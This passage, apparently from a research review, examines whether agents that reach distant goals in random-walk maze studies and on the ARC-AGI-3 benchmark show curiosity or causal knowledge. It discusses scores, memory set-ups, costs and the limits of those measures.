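Random exploration can be a hard baseline to beat. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on random walks through simulated mazes and then tested whether it could reach distant goals. The agent received no rewards during training and no information about the goals during the walks.

The agent learns how the walk connects places over different lengths of time. For a place x, a place y and a gap of τ steps, it estimates

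G(x, y, τ) = log [p(y | x, τ) / p(y)]

where p(y) is how often y occurs in the record overall. If the robot is at the loading bay on 0.1 per cent of all steps, but on 2 per cent of the steps that come 50 after leaving the lift, the ratio is 20 and G is 3.0. Short gaps show which places are next to each other, and long gaps show which regions connect.

To reach a goal, the agent uses a separate model to predict the immediate result of each action, then picks the action that most increases the probability of reaching the goal. After acting, it observes where it actually is and repeats the calculation, so errors in its one-step predictions don't build up over a long imagined route.

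On random pairs of places at least 20 cells apart, the agent reached the goal 97 per cent of the time in a large maze and 85 per cent in a giant one, using a "greedy" planning rule, which acts on whichever time gap promises the most progress. The best of the other methods trained on random data managed 47 and 30 per cent. The comparison was uneven, because the new agent learned from 4 million recorded moves and the others from 1 million. But with a 1-million-step walk, it still succeeded on 91 per cent of the benchmark's official tasks in the large maze and 49 per cent in the giant one, compared with at most 49 and 2 per cent for the others. (For the giant maze, its one-step model had learned from 10 million moves.)

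Coverage of the maze mattered a great deal. Kong and colleagues confined some of the 4-million-step walks to part of the maze and measured success on the official tasks.

| Share of the maze open to the walk | Success in the large maze | Success in the giant maze |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | 24% | 3% |
| 75% | 56% | 36% |
| 100% | 92% | 76% |

These mazes were easy to cover at random. Even a walk of 100,000 steps passed each cell of the large maze about 136 times and each cell of the giant one about 73 times. Random walks can be much slower elsewhere. Doubling the distance a walk typically covers takes four times as many steps, so a robot moving randomly along a corridor needs about 100 moves to get past ten rooms and a million to get past a thousand. Finding a specific sequence of actions at random is even harder. If the basement opens only after five particular actions in a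 row, and the robot has eight actions to choose from, a random attempt has a 1 in 8⁵ = 32,768 chance of succeeding.

Random exploration is hard for a curious agent to beat in a small open maze. Beating it shows much less in a building with long corridors or locked sections, where a simple rule such as visiting the least-visited room would be a fairer baseline.

Acting at random can also be a strong baseline during the test itself. In a simulated apartment, a random policy reached 38 per cent of distant goals within the allowed steps. Kong and colleagues' planner reached 71 per cent when it had both images and its position, but with only its position it kept turning on the spot and reached none.

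The agent learns which places follow one another while the walls don't move, so it doesn't need a causal model of doors and locks. Both its models are fixed once planning starts, and if a guard locked a passage, the learned connections would be out of date. The main comparisons were with other learning methods rather than with curiosity-driven exploration, so they don't show whether a curious agent would have collected better data. Still, they show that reaching faraway goals after unrewarded exploration is poor evidence of either curiosity or causal knowledge.

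### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which Courtis and colleagues used, comes closer to the proposal's setting. It puts an agent in turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the foundation running the benchmark tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. To score well, an agent therefore has to learn the rules from few interactions.

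At the launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent, and the best scored 0.50, as Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported. By late July, the highest score was 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The scores in the autumn were far higher:

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
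| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model, 100.00 per cent for GPT-6.2 and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the set-up. Claude Fable 5.2's score presumably comes from an adapted set-up. The standard scores for November come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its companion, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the one for Claude Fable 5.2.

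In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that these features had already raised an older model's score on the public games, that of GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same scale. Anyone comparing two ways of exploring would need to give both agents the same memory, because otherwise a higher score could come from better memory rather than better exploration.

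With the adapted set-up and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Frontier models that work out a game's mechanics generally then play about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even in games they could solve.

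Counting actions leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. But more thinking didn't always cost more. On the standard set-up, the model scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 at maximum reasoning effort, and 35.2 per cent for about $50,000 with reasoning turned off.

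The results are good evidence that these systems can build working models of unfamiliar worlds by acting in them. GPT-6 Astra recorded in its notes where objects were, how long each movable part was, and which parts to extend or shorten, and in what order. When given coding tools, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. A player's moves are interventions, so a model that correctly predicts their results contains some causal knowledge.

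ARC Prize acknowledges that the games in its benchmark are deterministic and closed-ended. An agent playing them therefore never has to tell noise from a changed mechanism. The benchmark also scores the agent's progress through the levels, not its causal model. Suppose a button lights a lamp and opens a gate. An agent can finish the level while believing that the lamp opens the gate, since pressing the button works either way. To catch the mistake, researchers would have to edit the game so that the lamp lights without the button being pressed, then ask the agent whether the gate will open.

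Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the symbolic models but considered their robustness the key unanswered question. One could test robustness directly by changing one rule in a game the agent has mastered and counting how many actions the agent takes to recover.

Researchers can also look at a model's reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. The comparison could reveal a false belief that did no harm. It would be harder for GPT-6 Astra's best runs, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapted set-up preserves.

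The scores provide very little evidence about whether an agent would seek out novelty unprompted. The games give it no instructions, but it has to explore to clear their levels. Because the benchmark counts actions, an agent that spent twenty of them studying a mechanism irrelevant to the current level would gain nothing unless a later level used it. The robot that finds a key card a week before any delivery requires it would look inefficient by this standard. The island study is more relevant because its agents had no task, although most had a file describing them as curious.
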